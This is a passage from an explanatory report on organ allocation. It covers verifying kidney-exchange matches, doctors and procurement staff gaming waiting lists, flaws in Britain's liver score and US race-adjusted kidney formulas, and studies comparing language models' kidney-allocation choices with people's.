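A platform can publish any of these and keep the rest private. Britain publishes its rule and the results of its runs but not its patients' data, and the NKR's matching program is proprietary.

Publishing a rule doesn't show that anyone followed it. *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2023) describes an audit of more than 18,200 admissions to Chicago's elementary schools, nearly 6,900 of which failed. Some principals didn't know all the admission rules, which were scattered across several places, and others knew the rules and broke them. One principal improperly admitted her own four children, a niece and a nephew. Some of the failures may have been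 only paperwork errors. In Boston, a mistake in 2020 stopped many students from applying to the city's selective schools, and a student's tutor found it before the school system's auditors did.

Publishing the code would help, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the published program was the one that ran. Even if it was, its answer could be wrong. *A proof system for certifying symmetry and optimality reasoning in integer programming* (2023) reports that solvers have repeatedly returned incorrect results, and that proving their code correct seems prohibitively difficult with today's tools. In *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025), independent checks found that the commercial solver Gurobi had wrongly reported a solution as optimal nine times, on four problems. Kidney exchange platforms rely on the same kind of solver, though these problems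 weren't kidney pools.

### A proof that no better plan exists

An outsider can check the program's answer without checking the program itself. Along with the plan, the solver can return the prices it used to rule out other cycles, as described in the first section, with one price for each pair and none below zero. The prices must be high enough that no permitted cycle or chain has a weight greater than the sum of its members' prices. Since a plan uses each pair at most once, no plan can then have a total weight greater than the sum of all the prices. If the proposed plan's weight equals that sum, no better plan exists.

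In the five-pair pool, the plan has four transplants, and the prices were 2 for pairs 2 and 4 and 0 for the others.

| Permitted exchange | Weight | Combined prices |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs 1 and 2 | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Pairs 2, 3 and 4 | 3 | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 |
| Pairs 4 and 5 | 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 |

No weight exceeds the total of the prices beside it, and all the prices add up to 4, so no plan can produce more than four transplants. The checker doesn't need to know how the solver found the prices. An ordinary computer can quickly test every swap and three-way cycle in a pool of 200 pairs, which has at most 19,900 two-way swaps and about 2.6 million three-way cycles. There are too many long chains to list, so their proofs need a more compact model, such as the one with a variable for each arrow at each position.

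Sometimes prices alone can't prove that a match is the best possible. Suppose a programme allows only two-way swaps, and any two of pairs 1, 2 and 3 can swap with each other. Only one swap can go ahead, for two transplants, but no valid prices add up to less than 3. The solver then has to split the problem into two cases. If pairs 1 and 2 swap, pair 3 has no partner, and the total is 2 transplants. If they don't, both remaining swaps include pair 3, so a price of 2 on pair 3 and 0 on the others proves that the total can't exceed 2.

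*Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) defined a standard file format for this sort of reasoning. The file is a list of statements, each following from earlier ones by a simple rule, so people who aren't experts on solvers can write their own checkers. Similar proofs are routine in some fields. According to *The Refutation Gap* (2026), the main contest for programs that solve logic puzzles called SAT problems has required them for about a decade.

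The extra computing is manageable for pools of today's size. In the tests that revealed Gurobi's errors, producing a proof typically made another solver about 11 per cent slower, and checking the proof took nearly six times as long as finding the solution. Those ratios may differ for kidney pools, but British match runs are quick to solve.

### What the proof leaves out

This kind of proof shows only that a plan is best for the data used in the run. Suppose someone deletes the arrow from pair 5 to pair 4 by falsely recording that the donor and patient are incompatible. The only cycles left are the swap between pairs 1 and 2 and the three-way swap, so the program picks the three-way swap. A price of 3 on pair 2 and 0 on the others proves that this is the best plan. The proof is valid, but patient 3 has gained a kidney, patients 1 and 5 have lost theirs, and the total has fallen from four to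 three.

Pair 5's hospital could catch this if the platform showed it every arrow into and out of its own pairs before the run. The platform could also publish a digital fingerprint of the whole input file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. These steps guard against tampering by the operator, but they don't reveal a pair that a hospital has held back or a false statement in a patient's medical record. Finding those requires checking the hospital's own files, for instance through random audits.

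Someone also has to translate the written rule into a numerical model. *RPX* (2026), a system for checking optimisation models that AI agents have rewritten, certifies only how one numerical model relates to another. Someone must separately check that either model matches the written rule. Britain's five goals would need five proofs, each holding the results of the earlier goals fixed. A person would still have to confirm that the model counts a three-way exchange that contains a two-way exchange as the policy intends.

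The checks also can't detect favouritism in how ties are broken. In the earlier example, patient 1 can swap with either patient 2 or patient 3, but not both. A price of 2 on pair 1 proves that either swap is optimal, so an operator who always favoured patient 2 would pass every check.

To let others check how ties are broken, the platform can give each pair a random number after the pool closes and, among matches that tie on every other goal, choose the one with the highest total. If patients 2 and 3 are tied for a kidney and their pairs draw 0.31 and 0.74, patient 3 gets it, and one more proof can show that no tied match has a higher total. The numbers have to come from a public draw that the operator doesn't control, or staff could keep drawing until their favourite won. A platform that shuffles its solver's input can record the shuffled order instead. That is easier to set up, but a checker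 then needs the same software with the same settings to reproduce the result. Neither method makes patients' chances as equal as a lottery designed for that purpose.

### How many participants would have to compare notes?

Checking a proof requires all of the pool's data, but participants usually know only their own case. Grigoryan and Möller ask how many participants must combine their information to expose a departure from the rule. A group detects a departure if its results would be incorrect no matter what the other participants had reported. A rule's auditability index is the smallest number *n* such that, for every departure, some group of at most *n* participants can detect it. For practical purposes the best value is 2, and the worst is the total number of participants.

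Two common ways of assigning school places are at opposite extremes of the index. One is Immediate Acceptance, which has an index of 2. Each school permanently admits students who ranked it first, in order of priority, and only then considers those who ranked it second. If Ana and Ben both ranked the same school first, and it rejected Ana but admitted Ben with a lower priority score, they can prove the error by comparing letters.

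Under Deferred Acceptance, a school holds its offers provisionally and drops a student if one with higher priority applies later. Take three students and three schools with one place each:

| Student | First choice | Second choice | Has top priority at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | Y |
| Ben | Y | Z | Z |
| Cleo | Z | X | X |

The correct result gives all three students their first choice, because each prefers a different school. Suppose that officials give everybody their second choice instead. Ana and Ben compare letters and find nothing wrong, because they would have gotten the same results if Cleo had ranked X first. She would have taken Ana's place there, Ana would have taken Ben's at Y, and Ben would have gone to Z. The third student's ranking could likewise explain the results of any other two. Proving the error takes all three students' records, so an auditor who is missing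 one student's records can't do it.

The index also measures how much private information an accusation would reveal. Two students' records are enough for a court case under Immediate Acceptance, whereas Deferred Acceptance may require everyone's. But Immediate Acceptance, though easier to audit, is also easier to manipulate, because parents can gain by misstating their first choice, which they can't do under Deferred Acceptance.

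A kidney exchange match is relatively hard to check. Suppose the operator of the five-pair pool wrongly picks the three-way swap. Pairs 1, 2, 4 and 5 can prove the mistake by combining their records, which show that two swaps would have served four patients. The proof needs all four pairs' records. Without pair 5's, for example, the others can't rule out that pair 5 was unable to swap with pair 4, in which case the three-way swap would have been right.

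Matches are easier to check when the goods are simpler to allocate than kidneys. *Allocating with Priorities and Quotas* (2022) studies publishing cutoffs, such as the lowest priority at which anyone received a place. If even one person above the cutoff got nothing, something went wrong. But in kidney exchange a high score doesn't guarantee a place, because the patient also needs a compatible donor and a cycle or chain to join.

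### Would the operator gain by cheating?

Officials can depart from a rule by accident, but some operators profit from departing from it. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call a departure safe if what each participant sees is consistent with the operator having followed the rules. A mechanism is credible if the operator cannot gain from any safe departure.

"Credible Auctions: A Trilemma" gives the example of a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. You bid $100, win, and receive a bill for $99. Somebody else may have bid $99, or the next bid may have been $60 and the auctioneer invented the higher one. You can't tell, so the auction isn't credible. If the winner pays their own bid, the auctioneer has no second bid to exaggerate, but bidders have a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them, so the auction isn't strategyproof.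 In an ascending auction, bidders can stay in until the price passes what the item is worth to them, and an auctioneer who invents bids risks driving the real bidder away. That auction is both credible and strategyproof, but it takes several rounds.

Akbarpour and Li proved that, among auctions that earn the seller the most and charge only the winner, none can be sealed-bid, strategyproof and credible at once. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that even the sealed-bid auction where winners pay their own bid stops being credible if the seller has private information about her costs.

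By this standard, a patient can't check whether a kidney exchange follows its rules. Almost any message a platform sends to one patient has an innocent explanation, because "no match" may simply mean that no donor was suitable. An operator with a reason to favour certain hospitals could do so without any one patient noticing. Cryptography can overcome some of these limits, but *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) warns that an auctioneer who carries all the messages can tamper with them on the way. A kidney platform should therefore post its fingerprint of the input data where everyone can see it, because if it sent the fingerprint to each hospital privately, it could send them different ones.

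### Computing a match without seeing the records

Medical privacy is a good reason not to publish the pool's data, but it doesn't rule out an outside check. The simplest solution is to give the data and the proofs to a confidential auditor, such as a university or regulator. The operator would still hold complete records, which it could lose or misuse. Secure multi-party computation avoids this by letting several computers calculate a result together without giving any of them access to the data.

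The usual building block is secret sharing. To hide the number 7, a hospital can split it into 34, 91 and 82 and send one part to each of three computers. The parts add up to 207, and the last two digits give 7. Each part looks random by itself. If another hospital splits 5 into 60, 13 and 32, each computer adds the two parts it holds and keeps the last two digits, which gives 94, 4 and 14. These add up to 112, and the last two digits give the correct sum, 12. The computers can also multiply hidden numbers, but they have to exchange messages to do so, and a match run needs an enormous number of multiplications and comparisons.

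*A Privacy-Preserving Protocol for the Kidney Exchange Problem* (2020) introduced the first privacy-preserving method for kidney exchange, which used exhaustive search. Breuer, Hein and colleagues (2022) replaced that search with integer programming in *Solving the Kidney Exchange Problem Using Privacy-Preserving Integer Programming*. Breuer, Meyer and Wetzel (2023) then dropped the guarantee of finding the best plan to make the computation faster in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Approximation of the Kidney Exchange Problem*.

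| Method | Pairs | Running time | Finds the best plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, improved version | 12 | 4 hours | Yes |
| Integer programming, 2022 | 30 | 24 hours | Yes |
| Integer programming, later version | 40 | Over 105 minutes | Yes |
| Approximate method | 40 | 4 seconds | Not always |
| Approximate method, protected against manipulation, slower network | 200 | Under 4 hours | Not always |

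Four hours is acceptable for a pool of 200 pairs, about the size of an American match run. But the approximate method can arrange fewer transplants than the best plan, because it repeatedly takes the exchange with the greatest weight. In the five-pair pool, it would choose the three-way swap and miss the plan with four transplants. On American data it matched about 80 per cent as many pairs as the best plan in pools of more than 50, and never less than half as many. Breuer and colleagues found in simulations that the loss over several years was very small, because pairs that miss out in one run can match in a later one. They accept that countries with a working exchange may not tolerate any loss, and suggest the method for places such as Germany and Brazil, where fears of manipulation had kept exchange illegal.

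These methods handle cycles but not chains, which is a serious limit for the NKR. The 2022 method also assumes that the computers follow their instructions, so it protects privacy better than it prevents cheating. The approximate method can guarantee a correct result if fewer than half of the computers cheat, but it then takes about six times as long. None of these methods prevents a hospital from entering false data, and hiding the records makes false entries harder to investigate later. For platforms that already hold the data, an auditor with the proofs would be cheaper and wouldn't reduce the number of transplants.

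### Is a check as good as an explanation?

Doctors have accepted matching programs that they can't follow. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that kidney exchanges switched from simple rules that everybody understood to integer programming, and that extensive testing beforehand was essential to winning doctors' trust. "Sometimes the community chooses efficiency over explainability," they write. They don't cite a survey of doctors, and one of them, Tuomas Sandholm, helped develop the algorithms, but the programs are in wide use.

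The doctors' example shows that people can do without an explanation of how a program searches, but not that they can do without reasons for its choices. The doctors knew what the program was designed to maximise, and they could examine every proposed donor and refuse, as hospitals in the American pilot usually did. It is easier to trust a program when people can reject its mistakes. Patients whom the program leaves out don't have this protection, because there is no offer to examine.

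Tests show that a program usually finds good plans, while a proof shows that it found the best one in a particular run. A proof is the better substitute for understanding the search, because people can check the plan without knowing how the program found it. But the proof only shows that the plan is best under the program's weights. If a system learned those weights from old records, the proof would give no one a reason to accept them. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that if the rules for evaluating hospitals are opaque, distrustful doctors may fall back on worse practices.

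A platform could use its existing tools to explain why a patient wasn't matched. It would force the patient into the plan, solve the problem again and compare the totals. Patient 3 in the five-pair pool would learn that one exchange could have included them, but that choosing it would have meant three transplants instead of four. Another patient might learn that no donor in the pool was suitable, or that they lost a random draw. None of these messages identifies anyone else, and an auditor could check them all against the same data.

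In December 2025 the American government proposed a similar disclosure for kidneys from deceased donors. When a hospital declines such a kidney on a patient's behalf, the patient may never hear of it. Under the proposal, hospitals in a mandatory Medicare payment trial would tell patients about declined offers. The National Kidney Foundation supported the idea (NKF 2025). Most people in its focus groups wanted more information but also the right to opt out. Pesh Patel, a patient whose exchange fell through twice when donors changed their minds, wondered, "Is it better not to know?"

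The government dropped the proposal in 2026. The American Hospital Association attributes this to concerns that it and others had raised. The final rule also removed an existing duty to review declined offers, according to CMS's *Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) Model Frequently Asked Questions*. But it added a different notice, described in CMS's *Increasing Organ Transplant Access Performance Year 2 Model Update* (2026), in which hospitals must tell Medicare patients within ten days if they become ineligible for offers, give the reason and explain how to become eligible again.

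The notice that survived is the one patients can most easily act on. A patient who learns that a missing test result has made them ineligible can take the test or point out that the record is wrong. News of a declined kidney is harder to use because the kidney has already gone elsewhere, but a patient who hears of many refusals could ask the surgeon why or move to another hospital. A kidney exchange could use the same distinction to decide what to tell patients. Those with no suitable donor in the pool can act on that news and should hear it promptly, while those who narrowly missed being matched might reasonably prefer not to be told after every run.

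## What goes wrong when a score or an official can change the order?

Patients without a living donor wait for an organ from someone who has died. About 100,000 people are on American waiting lists, most of them for a kidney, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026). When a donor dies, a computer program ranks the compatible patients by urgency, waiting time, distance and other factors. Staff at the regional organ procurement organisation offer the organ to the first patient's doctor and move down the list until a doctor accepts.

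A ranked list is easier to follow than a search for cycles and chains, but it gives people more ways to change the result. In a kidney exchange, hospitals can withhold pairs. On a waiting list, doctors can choose treatments that raise a patient's rank, and procurement staff can skip patients. The ranking formula can also be wrong, and then patients lose out even if everyone follows it.

### Heart patients and balloon pumps

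On 18 October 2018 the American transplant network replaced its three urgency levels for heart patients with six. *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy* explains that most patients had been in the top level, so the old rules did little to rank them by urgency. The new rules relied heavily on the type of machine supporting a patient's heart. Patients on an intra-aortic balloon pump, which inflates and deflates a balloon in the main artery in time with the heartbeat, went into the second-highest level. Stable patients who could live at home with a long-term implanted pump dropped to the fourth.

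Doctors soon changed the machines they used. Anagnostides and colleagues report that the share of heart transplant recipients who had been on a balloon pump beforehand rose from 7.0 to 24.9 per cent. The pump can cause bleeding and reduce blood supply to abdominal organs, so there are medical reasons not to use it on patients who don't need it.

Anagnostides and colleagues call this the "device game". The rules treat the pump as a sign of urgency, but the doctor who wants a heart for the patient also decides whether to insert the pump. Waiting time has a similar weakness. Patients rise in the ranking the longer they wait at the same level, which gives hospitals a reason to register them early. The sickest patients can't wait long enough to benefit. Nearly 14 per cent of deaths among the most urgent patients came within a week of joining the list.

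### Crossing a threshold at a cost

Computer scientists study this behaviour as strategic classification. People know roughly how a rule sorts them, and they change the features it uses when the gain outweighs the effort or expense.

Suppose 100 heart patients have true urgency scores from 1 to 100, one at each score, and officials want to give priority to the 20 patients above 80. Doctors can raise a patient's recorded score through more aggressive treatment. Each extra point carries a medical risk of 1 unit, and priority is worth 10 units, so doctors will raise the score of any patient within 10 points of qualifying. The patients from 71 to 80 all reach 81, so 30 patients have priority instead of 20. If officials share 20 hearts at random among those 30, on average about seven go to patients who were not meant to have priority.

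Officials could respond by requiring a score above 90. Patients with scores from 81 to 90 would still find it worthwhile to qualify, and those from 71 to 80 would not, so priority would go to the right 20 people. But ten of them would have gone through risky treatment only to prove that they deserved priority. A patient with a score of 85 whose doctor refused to give the treatment would lose priority.

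A balloon pump is a reliable sign of urgency only if its risk deters doctors from using it on patients who are less ill. After 2018, the priority that came with a pump seems to have outweighed the risk for many of those patients too, so officials can infer less about urgency from its use.

One remedy Anagnostides and colleagues propose is to rely more on features that are hard to manipulate. The network could also replace its levels with a continuous score, as it has for lungs, so that a small change in treatment no longer brings a big jump in priority, though doctors could still raise the score. Ignoring devices entirely would throw away useful information, since some patients have a pump precisely because they are very ill.

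Their other remedy is random audits, with a penalty if a medical board finds that a patient didn't need the device. In the example above, suppose the board checks one case in ten, always spots an unjustified treatment and takes the priority away. A doctor who cheats still gains 10 units in nine cases out of ten, an average of 9. The penalty must exceed 90 units for the doctor to lose on average by cheating.

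But boards make mistakes. If this board wrongly condemned one in five justified treatments, honest doctors would lose an average of 2 units each time they used the treatment, and might withhold it from patients who would benefit only slightly. Doctors already have to justify a pump with measurements of the patient's heart function, but Anagnostides and colleagues think this requirement leaves too much room for the device game.

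### Skipping patients on the list

Procurement staff can change the order more directly. When they think an organ may go to waste, they can make an "open offer", letting a hospital they choose give it to any of its patients. These out-of-sequence allocations rose from 2 per cent of kidneys in 2020 to 18 per cent in 2023, according to Anagnostides and colleagues.

Pressure from regulators probably explains much of the rise. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), a reprinted *New York Times* investigation, describes how regulators began grading procurement organisations and planned to drop the lowest performers starting in 2026. Hospitals are also graded, partly on how many patients survive after a transplant, and often refuse organs. An open offer gets around the refusals. It also saves the procurement organisation money on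 staff, since hospitals pay a fixed fee for each organ however long it takes to place.

Some organisations made these offers early. A kidney can last up to 48 hours on a machine that pumps fluid through it, and the average transplant happens after about 20 hours. Mid-America Transplant in St. Louis required staff to switch to open offers after 12 hours, and later shortened this to eight hours and then six. In 2024, 37 per cent of the kidneys allocated out of sequence had above-average quality scores, although officials told the *Times* that they skipped patients only to place lower-quality organs that hospitals had repeatedly refused.

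Marcus Edsall-Parr, a 15-year-old in Michigan, had antibodies that ruled out almost every donor. In 2024 he was first on the list for an excellent kidney. An Illinois hospital already had the kidney for another patient, but it cancelled that operation. The kidney had been outside the donor's body for only ten hours, but the Texas procurement organisation LifeGift let the hospital give it to any of its patients. It went to a man 3,557 places further down the list. Marcus later received a less compatible kidney in worse condition and still needed dialysis two days a week. LifeGift's chief executive said the organisation had acted in good faith to place the kidney.

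Oversight was weak. The transplant network's review committee closed more than 99.5 per cent of these cases without action, usually because it concluded that the organ had been at risk. But the committee depended on records made by the staff it was reviewing, and several employees told the *Times* that they always entered "time constraints" as the reason, even when that was false.

HRSA launched a public dashboard of out-of-sequence allocations in August 2025, and its *A Year in Review* (2026) describes new compliance reports for all 55 procurement organisations. The rate of out-of-sequence allocation across all organs fell from about 20 per cent in 2024 to 9 per cent by early 2026.

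Some of that fall may exist only in the records. In December 2025, HRSA (2025) wrote to the network about a practice that Mid-America Transplant had described. When a hospital chose to give an organ to a backup patient, staff typically changed the first patient's "yes" to a "no". In the records, a skipped patient could then look like one whose doctor had declined the organ.

Anagnostides and colleagues would stop individual staff from deciding when to skip patients. Open offers could begin only after a fixed trigger, such as the organ having gone a set time without blood supply. Staff would then have to follow a public rule, for example by offering the organ to every hospital within a certain distance. Staff who wanted to reach a favoured hospital could still make slow calls until the time ran out, but officials could limit this by recording when each call took place. In January 2026 HRSA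 and the network's board were reviewing a draft protocol for kidneys that are hard to place.

Skipping patients may also reduce the number of donated organs. Anagnostides and colleagues argue that fewer people agree to donate when they lose trust in the system. The number of deceased kidney donors fell in 2025 for the first time in more than a decade. But Axios also mentions reports of teams removing organs from donors who still showed signs of life, so skipping patients is at most part of the explanation.

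### A liver score that stops counting after five years

Britain's liver scheme gives doctors much less room to change the order. Since March 2018, a national program has ranked patients by a Transplant Benefit Score, which uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to predict how much longer the patient would live with the liver than without it. *NHS Blood and Transplant's National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the scheme's aims as more years of life from each liver and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

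The score counts only the first five years after the transplant. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, explain why this works against the young. Younger patients tend to survive longer without a transplant, and about as long as older patients within five years of having one. These invented figures show the effect:

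| Patient's age | Years lived without transplant | Years lived with it, counting only five | Gain in the score | Years lived with it in total | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 30 | 27.5 |
| 65 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 12 | 11.3 |

The 65-year-old gets the liver, although the 35-year-old would gain more than twice as many years. The developers chose five years because longer records weren't readily available. A patient group had pointed out the problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began.

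Because most patients are predicted to live about four and a half of the five years after a transplant, the score mainly ranks them by how soon they would die without one. This rule is defensible, and follow-up studies found that the scheme saves more lives than the one it replaced. But the rule serves the aim of fewer deaths on the waiting list much better than the aim of more years of life. People could reasonably prefer either aim, but the choice of data committed the scheme to the first before anyone had debated it.

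The score also had a plain error. It predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without it. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) brought this result to wider attention. The developers had built separate models for the two groups from different data sources. For the first three years, cancer patients rarely received a liver through the score. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates in October 2022.

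Patients had little chance of correcting such errors. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, learned about the score by accident. Her doctors couldn't override it, and she had no right of appeal. When she asked for an explanation, officials repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She worked out how age affected the score by using an online calculator that a surgeon had built.

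A liver specialist claimed in the *Financial Times* that patients below 45 can't score high enough for priority. NHS Blood and Transplant disputes this. It told Narayanan and colleagues that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes. The score doesn't cover every liver. As *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* explains, hospitals choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. The 133 transplants disprove the claim that no patient below 45 can score high enough, but judging whether young patients had a fair chance would require knowing how many were waiting.

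### A formula that delayed Black patients

In the United States, doctors use a blood test to estimate how well the kidneys work, and for decades the formula raised the result for Black patients. *The Markup's Is the patient Black? (2025)* describes how this made their kidneys look healthier than they were, so they joined the transplant waiting list later.

Suppose patients qualify for the waiting list when their estimated kidney function falls to 20, and the formula raises Black patients' estimates by 16 per cent. A blood test that gives a white patient an estimate of 18, low enough to qualify, gives a Black patient 20.9, which is too high. If both patients' kidney function falls by 3 points a year, the Black patient qualifies about 11 months after the white patient. Because waiting time counts in the ranking, the delay also leaves the Black patient lower on the list after joining.

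This formula did harm without anyone gaming it. David Jones, a Harvard historian of medicine, told The Markup that many race adjustments began as well-meant attempts to tailor medicine to Black patients, but people didn't look carefully enough at how the adjustments worked in practice. The adjustment in this formula was easy to see, unlike the error in the British liver score. Doctors knew it raised Black patients' results, and many accepted it as medically sound.

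In July 2022 UNOS prohibited transplant hospitals from using the race adjustment. In January 2023 it required them to review their lists and correct the waiting times of affected Black patients. Waiting time is unusually easy to restore because a hospital can recalculate when a patient would have qualified and change the date. The correction came too late for patients who had died on dialysis or become too ill for a transplant. Other formulas still include race. The Markup cites a March 2025 count of 42 risk calculators that use race or ethnicity.

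### Are doctors gaming the rules or correcting them?

Many doctors would reject the word "gaming". Anagnostides and colleagues report the doctors' argument that urgency levels are rough and that an experienced doctor notices signs a formula misses. Raising a patient's status may then correct a bad rule, and strict limits on discretion would prevent such corrections. The British liver scheme supports this argument, because doctors couldn't override the score when they saw that it served a patient badly.

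Evidence from some heart patients supports this too. The 2018 rules rank patients largely by the devices they are on, and those devices don't generally help people with unusually stiff or thick hearts. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* found that most patients with these conditions or heart defects from birth joined the list at the fourth level but had reached the second by the time of transplant. They apparently moved up by being put on balloon pumps, although the rules allowed doctors to request exceptions for them. If these patients were as urgent as their doctors believed, the pumps corrected their ranking but exposed them to a medical risk that an easier exception process could have avoided.

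A lower death rate after a rule change doesn't prove that patients are living longer. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* compared high-urgency heart patients before and after the 2018 rule change, leaving out those on the most intensive form of life support. The share on balloon pumps rose from 12 to 42 per cent, deaths on the waiting list fell from 19 to 7 per cent, and survival three years after the transplant barely changed. But the death rate also falls if doctors move healthier patients into the high-urgency group. Suppose 19 of 100 very ill patients die. If 100 healthier patients join the group and three of them die, the rate drops to 11 per cent, although the same 19 very ill patients have died.

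A fairer test would use measurements taken before the pump went in. If doctors are correcting the rule, patients who get pumps now should have been about as ill beforehand as those who got them before 2018. If the recent patients were clearly healthier, and pumps were most common at hospitals facing the most competition for hearts, gaming would be the better explanation.

Most donors provide two kidneys, which allows a sharper comparison. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, found 4,313 American donors from 2020 to 2024 who had one kidney allocated by the list and the other out of sequence. If staff were skipping patients because of a donor's poor health, the kidney allocated by the list should have been hard to place too.

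| | Kidney allocated by the list | Kidney allocated out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's median place on the list | 9 | 462 |
| Median hours in cold storage | 19.4 | 24.1 |
| Median distance travelled (nautical miles) | 122 | 164 |
| Recipients with private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Recipients who had never needed dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median years on dialysis, for the others | 4.7 | 2.7 |

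In most of these cases a hospital near the top of the list had accepted the first kidney, but only one in seven of the second kidneys went to the same hospital. Staff also began skipping patients much earlier in the list over time, typically at about the 393rd place in 2020 and the 28th in 2024. The second kidneys travelled further and spent longer in storage, which is hard to reconcile with a need for speed. Recipients of the first and second kidneys survived at similar rates.

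The comparison doesn't rule out the officials' defence. One kidney can have damage that the other lacks, and the national data don't record it. The kidneys allocated out of sequence were more often right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and can be harder to transplant. A hospital that has accepted one doubtful kidney may also not want a second from the same donor. These reasons could explain many cases, but not why staff started skipping patients so much earlier in 2024 than in 2020.

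Differences between procurement organisations also suggest that some out-of-sequence allocation is habit. ConsultantLive reports that the out-of-sequence rate for livers ranged from 3.5 to 40.2 per cent. Some areas have more organs of doubtful quality or more cautious hospitals, but probably not enough to explain so large a gap.

Even honest discretion can work against patients who are hard to match. Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues (2026), in *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation*, studied 498 kidney transplants at the University of Wisconsin, 89 of them out of sequence. The hospital gave the out-of-sequence kidneys to older patients, who don't need a kidney to last as many years, and to patients with fewer antibodies, who are safer choices when time is short. Of these recipients, 10 per cent had a PRA score (a measure of antibodies) above 20, compared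 with 21 per cent of the others, and they had waited about 13 months less on average. Their transplants lasted about as well, and the two groups didn't differ significantly by race or sex. Each choice was medically reasonable, but together they moved kidneys away from patients who had waited longer and had fewer alternatives.

The recent fall in skipping offers another test of whether staff had mostly been rescuing organs. If they had, more organs should have gone to waste once they skipped fewer patients. Waste had risen while skipping was spreading, but procurement organisations were also recovering organs from older and sicker donors at the time. *HRSA's Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* tracks unused organs alongside out-of-sequence allocations, but the data leave out organs that no hospital accepted. Skipping is supposed to save those organs, so HRSA would have to add them before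 it could run the test.

Parajuli and colleagues couldn't tell why any of their 89 kidneys had left the normal order, because nobody had recorded the reasons in a standard form. They recommend that any fast-track system record them that way. If staff had to enter the reason, the time and the refusals so far before making an open offer, reviewers could check a claim of "time constraints" against how long the kidney had been in storage.

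## Do language models allocate kidneys as people would?

An exchange program maximises an objective that somebody wrote down. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have no such objective to look up. Developers train them on huge amounts of text and on people's feedback, and nobody decides how much weight a patient's age or waiting time should get. Researchers infer a model's priorities by describing patients to it and asking who should get the kidney.

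Hospitals may soon need to know whether language models allocate kidneys as people would. Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation has announced a project to use language models in organ allocation.

### Two patients and one kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* tested nine models on questions from earlier surveys of people: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. Newer versions have since replaced all of them.

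The first test used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, daily drinks or number of dependents. Each model answered the full set 60 times. Like most people, the models chose younger patients and lighter drinkers. They agreed with people less about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the patient with fewer dependents. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models agreed with people when nothing else differed, but not when age or drinking differed too.

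Answers also varied far more from person to person than they did when one model answered repeatedly. People chose the less popular patient in a pair about 17 per cent of the time, while the models departed from their usual choice between 0.2 and 6 per cent of the time.

In a second test, the models compared the eight patient profiles from Freedman's survey. Every model ranked the same two profiles highest and the same two lowest as people did. Among the other four, many models favoured light drinking over youth, whereas people favoured youth. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, even a heavy drinker with past cancer over a healthy 70-year-old who hardly drank. Based on the survey scores, about two in three people would have chosen the older patient. In effect, the DeepSeek models applied a strict order of criteria, as Britain's programme does, but nobody had chosen or published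 that order.

The third test included pairs of patients on which nearly everyone had agreed and pairs that had split people. The models matched people on the easy pairs, but on the contested ones most models often chose the patient whom the majority had passed over. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and to working hours afterwards, and less to waiting time and obesity. A committee might want advice on the contested pairs, since it wouldn't need any on the easy ones.

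The researchers also let the models choose to flip a coin. People in an earlier survey did so about 30 per cent of the time, but the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped most often, but still far less than people did.

Small changes in how the questions were presented could change the models' answers. When the researchers described the second patient first, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its choice in five of the 14 pairs and GPT-4o in one, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. When they asked each question without the earlier ones, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. A platform's points don't depend on the order of the patients, but these models had no single set of priorities.

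Some of the reported changes may come from the tests themselves. The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's answers. On the same two questions, six of the nine models gave one answer at the middle setting and the opposite answer at the lowest and highest settings. Chance doesn't easily explain that pattern, so the runs probably differed in some other way.

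### Training models on people's answers

Developers can adjust a model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a small set of examples. The same researchers collected 40 kidney choices from each of 132 people, trained four models on 30 of each person's choices and tested whether the models could predict the other ten. In one version people had to choose a patient, and in the other they could also flip a coin.

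| | Forced choice: before | Forced choice: after | Coin allowed: before | Coin allowed: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Decision tree | – | 78% | – | 64% |

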